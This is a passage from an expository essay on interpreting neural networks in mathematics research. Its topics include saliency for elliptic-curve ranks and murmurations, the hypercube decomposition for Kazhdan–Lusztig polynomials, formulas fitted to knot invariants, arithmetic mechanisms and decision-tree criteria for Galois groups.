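| Up to 10,000 | 36,837 | 99.81% | 1,229 | Same network |
| 100,000 to 110,000 | 39,667 | 99.27% | 10,453 | 98.54% |
| 200,000 to 210,000 | 38,905 | 98.74% | 18,807 | 97.53% |
| 300,000 to 310,000 | 36,742 | 98.34% | 26,800 | 96.63% |

The networks have three convolutional layers, whose filters span three neighbouring positions, followed by two layers of 128 units. Nearly all the parameters are in the first layer after the convolutions. With 26,800 primes this layer would have about 27 million weights, but the training set has only about 29,000 curves. More primes led to lower accuracy even though the extra traces can't remove information, and overfitting would explain this.

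The saliency scores are derivatives of class scores with respect to normalised traces. Bieri and colleagues averaged the absolute values of these derivatives over all ranks to compare the result with $\log p/\sqrt p$. They averaged the signed values within each predicted rank to get the *saliency curves*.

For conductors up to 10,000, the saliency curves for ranks 0 and 1 oscillate like murmurations early in training. Later the oscillation fades, and the rank 0 curve flattens and puts more weight on small primes, as a Mestre–Nagao sum does. For conductors from 300,000 to 310,000, with all primes up to 310,000, the rank 1 curve still oscillates prominently at the end of training.

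With primes only up to 10,000, the three higher conductor ranges show no murmuration pattern, probably because the pattern depends on $p/N$. In the 2022 averages, the wave first crosses zero when $p$ is about 0.13 times a typical conductor. That would be near $p = 14{,}000$ for conductors around 105,000 and near $p = 40{,}000$ for conductors around 305,000, both beyond the largest prime in the networks' input.

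### Testing whether the score is linear

To read a saliency curve as a list of weights, one has to know how nearly linear the class score is. Bieri and colleagues tested this with a first-order Taylor expansion. Starting at a curve with normalised traces $\mathbf{x}$, they used the gradient there to predict the score when every trace is zero:

$$S_v(\mathbf{0}) \approx S_v(\mathbf{x}) + \sum_p w_p(\mathbf{x})\,(0 - x_p).$$

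Rearranging gives

$$S_v(\mathbf{x}) \approx S_v(\mathbf{0}) + \sum_p w_p(\mathbf{x})\,x_p,$$

which looks like a Mestre–Nagao sum plus a constant. The *residual* is the difference between the two sides.

The residual is 0 for a linear score. For $S(x) = x^2$, the gradient is $2x$ and the right-hand side is $2x^2$, so the residual is as large as the whole change in the score, $x^2$. The residual is also as large as the whole change if the score has levelled off at $\mathbf{x}$, because the gradient there is zero. When the ratio of the residual to the score change reaches 1, the expansion is no more accurate than always predicting $S_v(\mathbf{0})$.

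Bieri and colleagues computed residuals for 1,000 test curves in every range and epoch. In the first three epochs, the median residual was at most 2.4% of the difference between the highest and lowest class scores, and the linear approximation gave the same rank as the network for every curve. Over all of training, the median residual ranged from about 0.3 to 1.0 of the score change. Bieri and colleagues conclude that the saliency scores act as coefficients of an approximately linear score early in training, and later only describe the network's average sensitivity.

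The late scores clearly fail the test. The evidence for the early ones is weaker than it looks from the 2.4%, because the two figures have different denominators. Suppose the constants give the four ranks scores of 1, 0.8, 0 and −1, and the traces change each score by about 0.05. A residual of 0.02 is then 1% of the difference between the highest and lowest scores but 40% of the change the traces make. The linear approximation would also give the same rank as the network every time, because the constants determine the answer. Something like this probably happened, since the networks gave every curve the same rank in the earliest epochs. The range of 0.3 to 1.0 covers all epochs, including the first three.

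A small residual would also not be enough to read the saliency scores as the weights of a single formula. The function $|x|$ has slope −1 on the left and 1 on the right, and the expansion is exact at every point except zero, but no single weight describes the function everywhere. The network uses $\max(0,t)$ units, so it is likewise linear plus a constant on each of many regions. The residual is the difference between the constant at $\mathbf{x}$ and the constant at zero, and it can be small even if the weights vary greatly from curve to curve. A stricter test would use the averaged saliency curve as one fixed list of weights, apply it to every test curve, and measure the accuracy.

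### Why early saliency looks like a murmuration

The early oscillation has a simple explanation, which Bieri and colleagues give for a linear score trained from small random weights. For one curve, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight $w_p^{(v)}$ is $(P_v - y_v)\,x_p$, where $P_v$ is the predicted probability of rank $v$, and $y_v$ is 1 if that is the true rank and 0 otherwise. While the weights are close to zero, $P_v$ is nearly the same for every curve. Suppose it equals $\pi_v$, the proportion of curves with rank $v$. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ over $n$ curves then changes the weight by

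$$\Delta w_p^{(v)} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_E \big(y_v(E) - \pi_v\big)\,x_p(E) = \eta\,\pi_v\left(m_p^{(v)} - m_p\right),$$

where $m_p^{(v)}$ is the mean normalised trace among curves of rank $v$ and $m_p$ is the mean over all curves. If there are only ranks 0 and 1, this simplifies to

$$\Delta w_p^{(1)} = -\Delta w_p^{(0)} = \eta\,\pi_0\pi_1\,\mu_p,\qquad \mu_p = m_p^{(1)} - m_p^{(0)}.$$

The difference of class means, $\mu_p$, is the murmuration curve, which is the average for rank 1 minus the average for rank 0, in normalised units. The first step therefore copies the murmuration curve into the weights for rank 1 and its negative into the weights for rank 0. For conductors from 100,000 to 110,000, Bieri and colleagues plotted $\mu_p$ over the early saliency curve, smoothed over windows of 25 primes, and the two match closely.

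The derivation doesn't quite describe their training, though, because they used Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. If Adam trained a linear score, the first step would have the same size at every prime, and only its sign would depend on $\mu_p$. A convolutional network has no separate weight for each prime, so Adam affects it differently. The plotted match is therefore the main evidence, and the derivation gives a reason to expect it.

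By the same argument, an early saliency curve may add little, since anyone with a table of traces and ranks can compute $\mu_p$ with two averages and a subtraction. Bieri and colleagues write that one could imagine predicting murmurations from the early saliency curves, given the insight to examine them, but that in hindsight the match might have been expected. They also call it remarkable that the oscillation emerges although the average normalised trace has no visible murmuration. If that average includes all curves, the contributions of ranks 0 and 1 largely cancel. The network can separate them because it has the rank labels during training.

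Howard and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a smaller network, with opposite oscillations for the two ranks by the fourth epoch. They warn that this shows the network giving weight to the region where the known signal is strongest, rather than discovering murmurations independently. Murmurations were already known before they appeared in saliency curves.

A mathematician who examined only the most accurate network might well have missed the murmurations, because Mestre–Nagao weights dominate its saliency curve at low conductors. For a new problem, it makes sense to compute the class means first and plot them beside the saliency curve at several stages of training. Where the two agree, the network gives no information beyond the class means.

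If traces at different primes were independent within each rank and equally spread out, weights proportional to $\mu_p$ would be close to the best linear rule for telling rank 0 from rank 1. The later move away from these weights, towards small primes, suggests that the network is using relations between the traces, is no longer nearly linear, or is adapting to the curves of rank 2.

### What the controls exclude

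Bieri and colleagues averaged saliency over the same 3,000 test curves at every epoch, so changes in the saliency curve during training were not caused by averaging over different curves.

The predicted ranks still change, so a curve of rank 0 may count towards the rank 1 average in one epoch and the rank 0 average in the next. A second control groups the curves by true rank. The comparison with $\mu_p$ uses this grouping, so curves moving between averages can't explain the match. But the gradient is still that of the predicted rank's score, so a misclassified curve of rank 0 contributes the gradient for the wrong rank. Differentiating the true rank's score would remove this dependence on the predictions.

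For the third control, Bieri and colleagues generated 500,000 artificial sequences by drawing each trace independently from the Sato–Tate distribution, which describes how the normalised traces of a typical elliptic curve are spread. They ran the network trained on conductors up to 10,000 on these sequences, grouped the sequences by predicted rank and averaged the traces in each group. The averages for predicted ranks 0, 1 and 2 clearly separated, much as they do for real curves.

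The sequences contain no relations between primes, so the network can separate them into predicted ranks without such relations. This separation is not evidence of murmurations in the artificial data, because the network itself sorted the sequences. If its score were a weighted sum of the normalised traces, independent random sequences with high scores would on average have larger traces at primes with positive weights and smaller traces at primes with negative weights. The group averages would be roughly proportional to the weights. The experiment therefore gives a second way to estimate the network's weights, without derivatives.

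Results on independent sequences are weaker evidence of how the network treats real curves, because they can't show whether it uses relations between traces to separate difficult cases. A more direct test would be to shuffle each prime's traces among real curves of the same rank and then measure the accuracy. Shuffling keeps the class means but destroys the relations.

### Reading the weights without derivatives

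Some networks are small enough to need no saliency calculation. *Predicting root numbers with neural networks* (Pozdnyakov, 2024) describes networks with at most 215 parameters, trained to predict the root number, which is expected to be 1 for even rank and −1 for odd rank. For each of 65,126 curves with conductor $N$ up to 16,384, Pozdnyakov divided the primes up to $N$ into 64 bins of equal width in $p/N$ and averaged the traces in each bin. Each convolutional filter covered all 64 bins, so it computed a weighted sum of the averages, which then passed through a $\max(0,t)$ unit. He also trained networks without the first four bins, which contain the primes up to $N/16$.

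| Number of filters | Test accuracy, all bins | Test accuracy, without the first four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 88.6% |

With one filter, the weights looked like a mixture of Mestre–Nagao weights and a murmuration. With two, the patterns separated into different filters. In the networks without small primes, most filters followed the murmuration. These networks were less accurate, which shows that the small primes matter and agrees with the late saliency curves for conductors up to 10,000.

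Pozdnyakov and Bieri et al. found the same two patterns with different inputs, networks and methods of interpretation, which is better evidence than either study alone. The two methods have different weaknesses. A filter's weights are exact coefficients, but only of bin averages. For a conductor of 16,384, the first bin gives all 54 primes up to 251 the same weight. Over that range $\log p/p$ falls from 0.35 to 0.02, so binning hides the steepest part of a Mestre–Nagao sum. It also amplifies murmurations by averaging out the noise in individual traces. Saliency curves have a separate value for each prime, but they describe a fixed linear rule only if the network is close to linear.

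A murmuration in a filter also doesn't guarantee that a few well-chosen primes will predict the root number. Pozdnyakov trained larger networks on primes near $N/25$, where the murmuration first peaks, for curves with conductors around $10^{10}$. The validation accuracy was 52.9%, barely better than guessing. The bias at each prime is so small that predicting the root number requires a great many primes.

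Bujanović, Kazalicki and Vlah (2025), in *Improving elliptic curve rank classification using multi-value and learned Mestre-Nagao sums*, built the weighted sum into the network instead of looking for it after training. The network learned one weight $w_p$ for each prime below 100,000 and computed $\sum_p w_p a_p/\sqrt p$. A second part predicted the rank from this sum and the conductor. They used about 17.4 million curves with conductors up to $10^9$ and compared the results with networks that received precomputed sums.

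| Input, besides the conductor | Correlation |
|---|---|
| $S_0$ with primes up to 10⁵ | 0.712 |
| One sum with learned weights | 0.728 |
| One sum with learned weights that depend on the conductor | 0.732 |
| $S_0$ with eight different upper limits | 0.787 |
| $S_0$ and another Mestre–Nagao sum, each with eight limits | 0.856 |

The learned weights were only slightly better than the classical ones, and Bujanović and colleagues had difficulty finding a formula for the weights that depend on the conductor. A network that combined eight copies of the classical sum, each stopping at a different prime, did better than the single learned sum. The learned weights may not be the best possible, since the network that learned them trained for only five epochs. But if the gap persists with longer training, one list of weights cannot express the whole rule for these curves, even if a saliency curve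 recovers that list perfectly.

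## From relevant features to an explanation of structure

A list of learned weights and a saliency chart each describe one network and one sample of curves. Both fall short of a theorem in three ways.

A saliency chart lists features without showing how they combine. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the functions $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ both give each feature an averaged saliency of 1/2, so their charts are identical. In the knot study, people showed how the features combine by defining the natural slope.

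The network's function may also differ from the true relation. A network that is right on 78% of knots is not computing the signature, and even one with a perfect test score could be wrong on untested inputs. The logistic regression for Tate–Shafarevich groups separated orders 4 and 9 with a threshold at log 6, but log 5 would have worked equally well.

Finally, a pattern found in a sample may not hold for every object, as a theorem must. Davies and colleagues write that their results hold only for the distribution they sampled from. Their first conjecture about knots fitted several datasets but was false.

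The paper's other main result, on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, shows how far people can bridge these gaps when the inputs are graphs with up to 362,880 vertices.

### The combinatorial invariance conjecture

We can write a permutation of 0, 1, 2 and 3 as a string such as 2301. An inversion is a pair in which the larger number comes first, so 0213 has one inversion and 2301 has four. In the *Bruhat graph*, an edge joins two permutations if swapping two entries turns one into the other. Each edge points upward to the permutation with more inversions. The *Bruhat interval* from $x$ to $y$ contains every permutation on an upward path from $x$ to $y$, with the edges between them. The interval from 0213 to 2301 has ten vertices: the two ends, four permutations with two inversions and four with three.

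In 1979 Kazhdan and Lusztig attached a polynomial $P_{x,y}(q)$ to each such pair. These polynomials govern the structure of many irreducible representations (the building blocks from which other representations are made). A computer can produce billions of them from their recursive definition, but the recursion doesn't show how the polynomial depends on the interval. One known link is that $P_{x,y}$ equals 1 exactly when every vertex of the interval has the same number of edges. In the example, the two ends have four edges each, the other eight vertices have three, and the polynomial is $1+q$.

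Lusztig and Dyer independently conjectured in the 1980s that the polynomial depends only on the shape of the interval. If this *combinatorial invariance conjecture* is true, someone who erased all the permutations from the drawing and kept only the dots and arrows could still, in principle, recover $P_{x,y}$, though the conjecture doesn't provide a way to compute it.

### Training on unlabelled intervals

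Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled interval. Most intervals have simple polynomials, so they kept only one interval per polynomial among graphs with the same number of vertices. This left 24,322 graphs for $S_9$, the group of permutations of nine objects.

Davies and colleagues used a message-passing network, modelling its design on known algorithms for labelled intervals. Each vertex starts with its counts of incoming and outgoing edges, then updates its information from its neighbours in each of four rounds. They treated predicting each coefficient as a separate classification problem.

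According to Davis, the accuracy on the four coefficients ranged from 63% to 98%. The researchers then tried other ways of presenting the interval. With a subgraph suggested by earlier work, the accuracies rose to between 95.6% and 99%. This was evidence for the conjecture and also suggested that the subgraph might contain enough information to compute the polynomial.

### An excess of extremal reflections

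To find out which parts of the graph mattered, they computed a loss-based saliency score for each vertex. The *salient subgraph* of an interval consists of the vertices whose absolute score exceeds the 99th percentile of absolute scores in the dataset, and the edges between them. The pattern also appeared at thresholds from the 95th to the 99.5th percentile.

The network had never received the labels, but the researchers restored them to compare intervals, then sorted the edges by which two entries each one swaps. A *simple reflection* swaps two neighbouring numbers, $i$ and $i+1$. An *extremal reflection* swaps the smallest or the largest number with another number. In $S_9$, 15 of the 36 possible swaps are extremal. The researchers retrained the model ten times and compared the salient subgraphs with ten random samples of the same size from the dataset.

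| Type of edge | Share in salient subgraphs | $t$ statistic | $P$ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Lower than in the dataset | 25.7 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Extremal | Higher | −13.8 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Other | Slightly higher | −3.2 | 0.01 |

The effect appeared when the network predicted the coefficients of $q^3$ and $q^4$, which mathematicians understand less well than the lower ones. The definition of the polynomials already suggested that simple and non-simple reflections would behave differently, but nobody had expected the extremal reflections to stand out.

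The small $P$ values show that the excess is reproducible across retrainings, but it may not come from anything the network learned about the polynomials, because gradients in a message-passing network also depend on the shape of the graph. Repeating the comparison after shuffling the polynomials among the intervals would separate the two explanations. Using a single threshold for the whole dataset also over-represents intervals on which the network was wrong or unsure, since the loss has larger gradients there. But the mathematicians needed only a hint from the saliency analysis, which they then tested by proving a theorem.

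### The hypercube decomposition

In *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022) consider the set $L$ of permutations in the interval from $x$ to $y$ that have 0 in the same position as $x$. They first considered $L$ because the edges that leave it, which are the ones that move 0, are among the edges that saliency had picked out. With 0 fixed, only the other numbers can move, so $L$ looks like an interval in a smaller symmetric group.

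In the example, $L$ consists of 0213, 0231, 0312 and 0321. Two edges lead out of $L$ from 0213, one to 2013 and one to 1203. These three vertices form a square with 2103, which lies above both 2013 and 1203. For larger intervals, the edges leaving $L$ at a vertex similarly span cubes and higher-dimensional hypercubes.

The formula works with a polynomial from which one can recover $P_{x,y}$,

$$P^{\partial}_{x,y}(q) = \frac{P_{x,y}(q) - q^{d}P_{x,y}(q^{-1})}{1-q},$$

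where $d$ is the number of inversions in $y$ minus the number in $x$. It is the sum of two pieces. The *inductive piece* comes from $L$ and uses polynomials already computed for smaller intervals. For the *hypercube piece*, let $E$ be the set of edges leading from $x$ out of $L$, and for each non-empty subset $I$ of $E$ let $\theta(I)$ be the top of the hypercube it spans. (If some of the edges end above others, only the highest ones count.) Then compute

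$$\tilde Q(q) = \sum_{\varnothing\ne I\subseteq E}(q-1)^{|I|-1}P_{\theta(I),y}(q)$$

and take $q^{d-1}\tilde Q(q^{-1})$.

In the example, $d = 3$ and all the smaller polynomials are 1. Each of the two edges contributes 1 to $\tilde Q$, and the pair contributes $q-1$, for a total of $1+q$. The hypercube piece is therefore $q^2(1+q^{-1}) = q + q^2$. The inductive piece is $1+q$, and the sum is $1+2q+q^2$. Multiplying by $1-q$ gives $1+q-q^2-q^3$. Since $P_{x,y}$ has degree at most 1 here, it consists of the constant and linear terms, $1+q$.

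Blundell and colleagues prove that this works for every interval in every symmetric group, not only for a sample. The proof uses the geometry of Schubert varieties and does not refer to the network. However, the result addresses a slightly different problem from the original one, because finding $L$ requires knowing where 0 is in each permutation, and the conjecture allows only the unlabelled graph.

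They therefore looked for a description of $L$ that doesn't mention labels. A *hypercube decomposition* is a part of the interval with three properties. It contains everything below some vertex; if it contains two adjoining edges of a square, it contains the whole square; and at each of its vertices, the edges leaving the part span hypercubes in the way just described. An interval can have many hypercube decompositions besides $L$, and the formula seems to give the right polynomial for all of them. They checked this for every interval up to $S_7$ and for over a million more in $S_8$ and $S_9$. They conjecture that it is always true, which would prove combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups.

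### An unfinished proof

As of 2026, nobody has proved the hypercube conjecture in general. *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (Barkley and Gaetz, 2024) proves it for intervals that start at the identity permutation, the first non-trivial class for which anyone had done so. Mathematicians already knew by other methods that combinatorial invariance holds for these intervals. Barkley and Gaetz also explain why knowing one good decomposition isn't enough. Two intervals can have the same shape while their versions of $L$ have different shapes, so one can't use the theorem to match their polynomials.

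Zannoni (2026), in *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions*, studies a newer conjecture that would also imply combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups. The conjecture is that a chain of comparisons connects all the sufficiently well-behaved decompositions of an interval. Zannoni proves that such a chain connects the standard ones ($L$ and three similar constructions), so the conjecture holds for intervals that have no other decompositions. Computer checks support the conjecture up to $S_6$.

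Some recent progress has come from other approaches. Zannoni reports that combinatorial invariance is now known to hold for intervals of length up to 10 in symmetric groups (the length is the $d$ of the formula), by a method that doesn't use hypercubes. In *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of $q$ in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (2026), Barkley, Gaetz and Lam prove that the interval determines the coefficient of $q$. Patimo had already shown this for a family of groups that includes the symmetric groups. The 2026 proof grew out of ideas of Dyer and Patimo. Gaetz recalls in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz* that the approach developed with DeepMind caused a lot of excitement about combinatorial methods.

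The original conjecture also covers other groups generated by reflections, where the hypercube approach can fail. The symmetry group of the icosahedron has an interval with five vertices just above the bottom and five just below the top, and Blundell and colleagues point out that this interval has no hypercube decomposition. A proof of their conjecture would therefore leave part of the general problem open.

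*Some open problems on Coxeter groups and unimodality* (2024) argues that an explicit algorithm for computing the polynomial from the unlabelled interval would be more satisfying than a proof of invariance alone. The hypercube conjecture would supply such an algorithm.

### What the network contributed

Davis considers the network's role here much greater than in the knot study, and he doesn't claim that ordinary statistics would have been enough. He also accepts that the mathematicians learned something unexpected about extremal reflections by using the network.

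He has reservations, though, because people designed the network around what they already knew and chose which versions of the input to try. He would like to know how many versions they tried, since this would show how much useless work the network saved them. *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (2025) quotes his overall verdict that deep learning is another tool for experimental mathematics and not a fundamentally new approach.

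Davis slightly understates the theorem. He writes that it shows only that one decomposition works and gives no method of finding the right one. But the theorem does identify a decomposition that works, $L$, which anyone with the labels can write down. It does not give a way to recognise $L$ without the labels.

His comparison of the two studies seems right. In the knot study, a search through 220 triples could have replaced the saliency chart. It is much harder to think of a simple search that would have singled out the extremal reflections, unless someone already suspected that the type of swap mattered. Even there, the saliency scores gave no information about hypercubes or how to combine the two pieces, and people had to find the formula.

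### Formulas from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Some methods try to extract the formula itself. Software can turn a Kolmogorov–Arnold network into a formula by replacing each of its one-variable functions with a similar-looking standard function, such as a sine or a logarithm. The paper that introduced these networks did this for the knot signature, using the cusp translations λ and $\mu = a + bi$.

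| Formula | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Natural slope, found by people | 83.1% |
| From the smallest network, no hidden units | 62.6% |
| From a network with one hidden unit | 71.9% |
| From a network with two hidden units | 84.0% |
| Ratio of two polynomials | 82.8% |

The slope alone did better here than the 81.6% that a Kolmogorov–Arnold network with 17 inputs reached on the same problem. So that network's lead over the original 78% may come from differences in the data or testing rather than from extra information in the other inputs.

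The most accurate formula is a tangle of sines, tangents, arctangents and exponentials that no topologist would try to prove. The ratio of polynomials is much closer to something usable:

$$\frac{4.76\,\lambda a}{6.05\,a^2 + 3.54\,b^2 + 3.09\,b}.$$

The researchers had to assume that the answer was a ratio before the software produced this formula. The natural slope is $\lambda a/(a^2+b^2)$. The fitted formula gives 0.74 times the slope for the stevedore knot and 0.73 times the slope for 12a52, so on these knots it is nearly a constant multiple of the slope, but at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 3$ the factor would be 1.03. The fit works because $3.54b^2 + 3.09b$ is close to $6.05b^2$ when $b$ is near 1.2, and because $a^2$ dominates when $b$ is small.

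A mathematician who knew about the cusp might guess the slope from this formula. Without that knowledge, they would have no reason, based on the accuracy, to replace 3.54 with 6.05 and delete the last term.

The fitted formula that reached 77.8% without the imaginary part is

$$\frac{2.94 - 2.92(1-0.10a)^2}{0.32(0.18-a)^2 + 5.36(1-0.04\lambda)^2 + 0.50}.$$

The formula is right for more than three quarters of the sample, but it can't be an exact law. Taking the mirror image of a knot reverses the sign of $a$ and must reverse the sign of the signature, yet at λ = 25 the formula gives 0.80 for $a = 1$ and −0.63 for $a = -1$, which differ in size. For a fixed positive $a$, the formula also peaks at λ = 25 and then falls, whereas the slope keeps growing in proportion to λ. The cusp of 12a52 is past that peak, with λ = 27.7.

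### Algorithms inside arithmetic networks

Interpretability researchers have gone further with small networks trained on arithmetic, by working out what the weights compute at each step. The standard example is addition modulo a prime $p$, where the network receives $a$ and $b$ and has to output the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$.

A saliency chart for this task is almost useless. The two numbers play the same role, so each would get about the same score, and the chart would show only that both matter. The weights reveal much more. Networks trained on this task often turn each number into angles $2\pi k a/p$ and $2\pi k b/p$ for a few whole numbers $k$, and represent these by their sines and cosines. Products of these give the sine and cosine of the summed angle, as in

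$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v.$$

The class score for a possible answer $c$ is then roughly

$$S_c = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder and is smaller for any other $c$. One value of $k$ would be enough in theory, but for $p = 113$ the largest cosine for a wrong $c$ would be only 0.0015 below 1. Using several values of $k$ widens this gap.

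The same idea extends to multiplication in other finite groups. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to each group element so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. If the matrices are unitary and different elements have different matrices, the real part of the trace of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$ is largest exactly when $c = ab$. A network can therefore find the product by comparing the real parts of these traces, which reduce to the cosines for modular addition.

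The true function in these tasks was known from the start. The algorithm is a new finding about networks, though it is based on long-known mathematical identities.

### Criteria for Galois groups

In *Machines Learn Number Fields, But How?*, Lee and Lee (2025) found new theorems by examining decision trees, which classify an object by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features.

The objects were number fields, which extend the rational numbers by adding a root of a polynomial. A *Galois* number field of degree 9 has nine symmetries, which form its Galois group. This group must be either the cyclic group $C_9$, in which one symmetry generates all the others, or $C_3\times C_3$. The features were the first 1,000 coefficients $a_n(K)$ of the Dedekind zeta function of a field $K$, where $a_n(K)$ is the number of ideals of norm $n$ in the field's ring of integers. *Machine-Learning Number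 Fields* (2020) had already classified Galois groups from such coefficients with high accuracy, but how the classifiers distinguished the groups remained unclear.

The database had 1,266 fields of degree 9. Always guessing the more common group would be right 78% of the time, while the trees reached 100% accuracy. One tree used only three of the 1,000 coefficients, $a_{27}$, $a_{343}$ and $a_{1000}$, whose indices are all cubes. For fields of degree 4, the trees first tested whether coefficients with square indices were zero, and a zero led to the answer "cyclic".

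This pattern led Lee and Lee to prove that, for every prime $\ell$, a Galois number field $K$ of degree $\ell^2$ has a cyclic Galois group if $a_{p^\ell}(K) = 0$ for some prime $p$. The coefficient is zero only if $p$ stays prime in $K$. The Galois group is then the same as that of a finite field with $p^{\ell^2}$ elements over one with $p$ elements, and such groups are always cyclic.

They also proved the converse, that every cyclic field of this kind has infinitely many such primes. These make up two thirds of all primes for degree 9 and half for degree 4. But the first 1,000 coefficients only cover squares of primes up to 31, so a cyclic field of degree 4 could have its first zero later. If the primes behaved independently, about one such field in 2,000 would be missed. This fits the degree 4 tests, where the trees were perfect in four of five runs.

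Another of their results is that a field of degree 9 with $a_{1000}(K) \le 4$ must be cyclic. Because 8 and 125 have no common factor, $a_{1000} = a_8a_{125}$. If the group is $C_3\times C_3$, each factor is at least 3, so the product is at least 9, and the theorem would also be true with 8 in place of 4. The 4 comes from the decision tree, which puts its threshold halfway between neighbouring values in the data. If the group is cyclic, the product can be 0, and halfway between 0 and 9 is 4.5.

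Lee and Lee acknowledge that there are other ways to determine these groups, and that for degree 4 one can simply check whether the field's discriminant is a perfect square. They value the new criteria because the criteria are so simple and nobody had stated them before the trees were examined. Interpreting a model doesn't always lead to something new. Lee and Lee recall that classifiers for the class numbers of real quadratic fields turned out to have learned results already known from Gauss's genus theory.

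### A new algorithm for an old map

*From Black Box to Bijection* and a 2026 follow-up start from a known function, the *zeta map*. A *Dyck path* of semi-length $n$ has $n$ up-steps and $n$ down-steps and never goes below its starting height. The zeta map turns each Dyck path into another, and no two paths have the same image. It connects different measures of paths used in the theory of the $q,t$-Catalan numbers.

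*From Black Box to Bijection* (2025) first trained an eight-layer transformer, which predicted the image with 99% accuracy for semi-lengths from 11 to 16. The researchers then shrank it to one encoder layer and one decoder layer, each with a single attention head, and trained it on data from the 742,900 paths of semi-length 13. The smaller model still reached 100% accuracy in every random configuration they tried. They reasoned that such a simple model must be carrying out an algorithm that a person could uncover.

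According to *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), studying the small transformer led to the *scaffolding map*, a procedure that moves through the path level by level around its peaks. The usual descriptions of the zeta map instead use a list of numbers called the area sequence. To the authors' knowledge, this is a first example of extracting a new explicit description of a well-studied combinatorial map from a trained sequence model.

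The gap between the network and the true relation was much easier to close because the chosen map was already known. The zeta map is defined for paths of every length, so the new procedure can be compared with it directly. No label-free procedure is known for the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, so researchers can only compare a candidate with computed examples until someone proves it correct.

*How to Use Deep Learning to Identify Sufficient Conditions* (2025) has the more modest goal of finding sufficient conditions, in a case study on $e$-positivity, a property of certain functions attached to graphs. A sufficient condition doesn't have to explain every case, so it may be easier to find than a full formula. Lee and Lee's zero coefficients are a condition of this kind, because a single zero is conclusive even though a finite list without zeros proves nothing.

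### Does a mechanism explain the mathematics?

One can object that this explains networks rather than mathematics. A network adds with cosines because of how it represents numbers and how it was trained, but trigonometry is not the reason 5 + 4 leaves remainder 2 on division by 7. A different architecture might learn another algorithm for the same sums.

The objection is correct about what a mechanism is. But a mathematician can treat the mechanism as a candidate and try to prove it, and once it is proved, its origin doesn't matter. The theorem about zero coefficients would be true even if the trees had used those coefficients by accident. The proof also shows why the theorem holds, which the trees don't.

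By the same reasoning, the theorem doesn't depend on the account of the network being right. Blundell and colleagues never showed that their network computed anything like the hypercube formula, and the theorem would still hold if the excess of extremal reflections had been an artefact of the graph's shape. Saliency and mechanistic methods differ in how much of the candidate they supply. Saliency gave a type of edge, the decision trees came close to giving the statement of a theorem, and the small transformer led to a whole procedure.

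The reply depends on the candidate being exactly right, or close enough for someone to repair. The fitted formulas for the signature are approximations, so none can be proved as an equation. Even the natural slope needed an error term, which came from studying counterexamples. A perfect description of a network that is wrong on 22% of knots would include the reasons for its mistakes, which are of no use to a topologist.

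Williamson argues that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might lie. The decision trees and the transformer did somewhat more than this, but on problems chosen to make that possible.

### Costs and failures

Direct methods usually require a model small enough to interpret. A network could still learn the zeta map after being reduced from eight layers to two, but on another problem a smaller network might lose its accuracy, and the accurate one would be too large for these methods. Saliency works on a network of any size and takes one backward pass per example.

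The inputs also have to be in a helpful form. Lee and Lee got their cleanest results from zeta coefficients, which are invariants of the field. They also trained models on the coefficients of a polynomial that defines the field. Infinitely many polynomials define the same field, so the database uses a rule to pick one, and these models depended heavily on that rule.

Even decision trees become hard to read as the problem grows. For degrees 6, 8 and 10, Lee and Lee found intricate trees in which only the prominence of perfect-power indices was still clear. Much like a saliency chart, these trees pointed to a few features, so Lee and Lee had to examine the data further by hand to find out which coefficient values occurred for which groups.

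The Kolmogorov–Arnold networks found three relations in the knot data, but topologists already knew all three, and the researchers say they discovered nothing new.

Careful researchers can also reach different conclusions from reading weights. One team described an algorithm based on representations in networks that multiply permutations of five objects. Another team later examined such networks and found an algorithm based on cosets, the equal-sized pieces into which a subgroup divides a group. Both accounts fitted much of the evidence. How to multiply permutations was already known, so no theorem about the task could show which account of the network was right.
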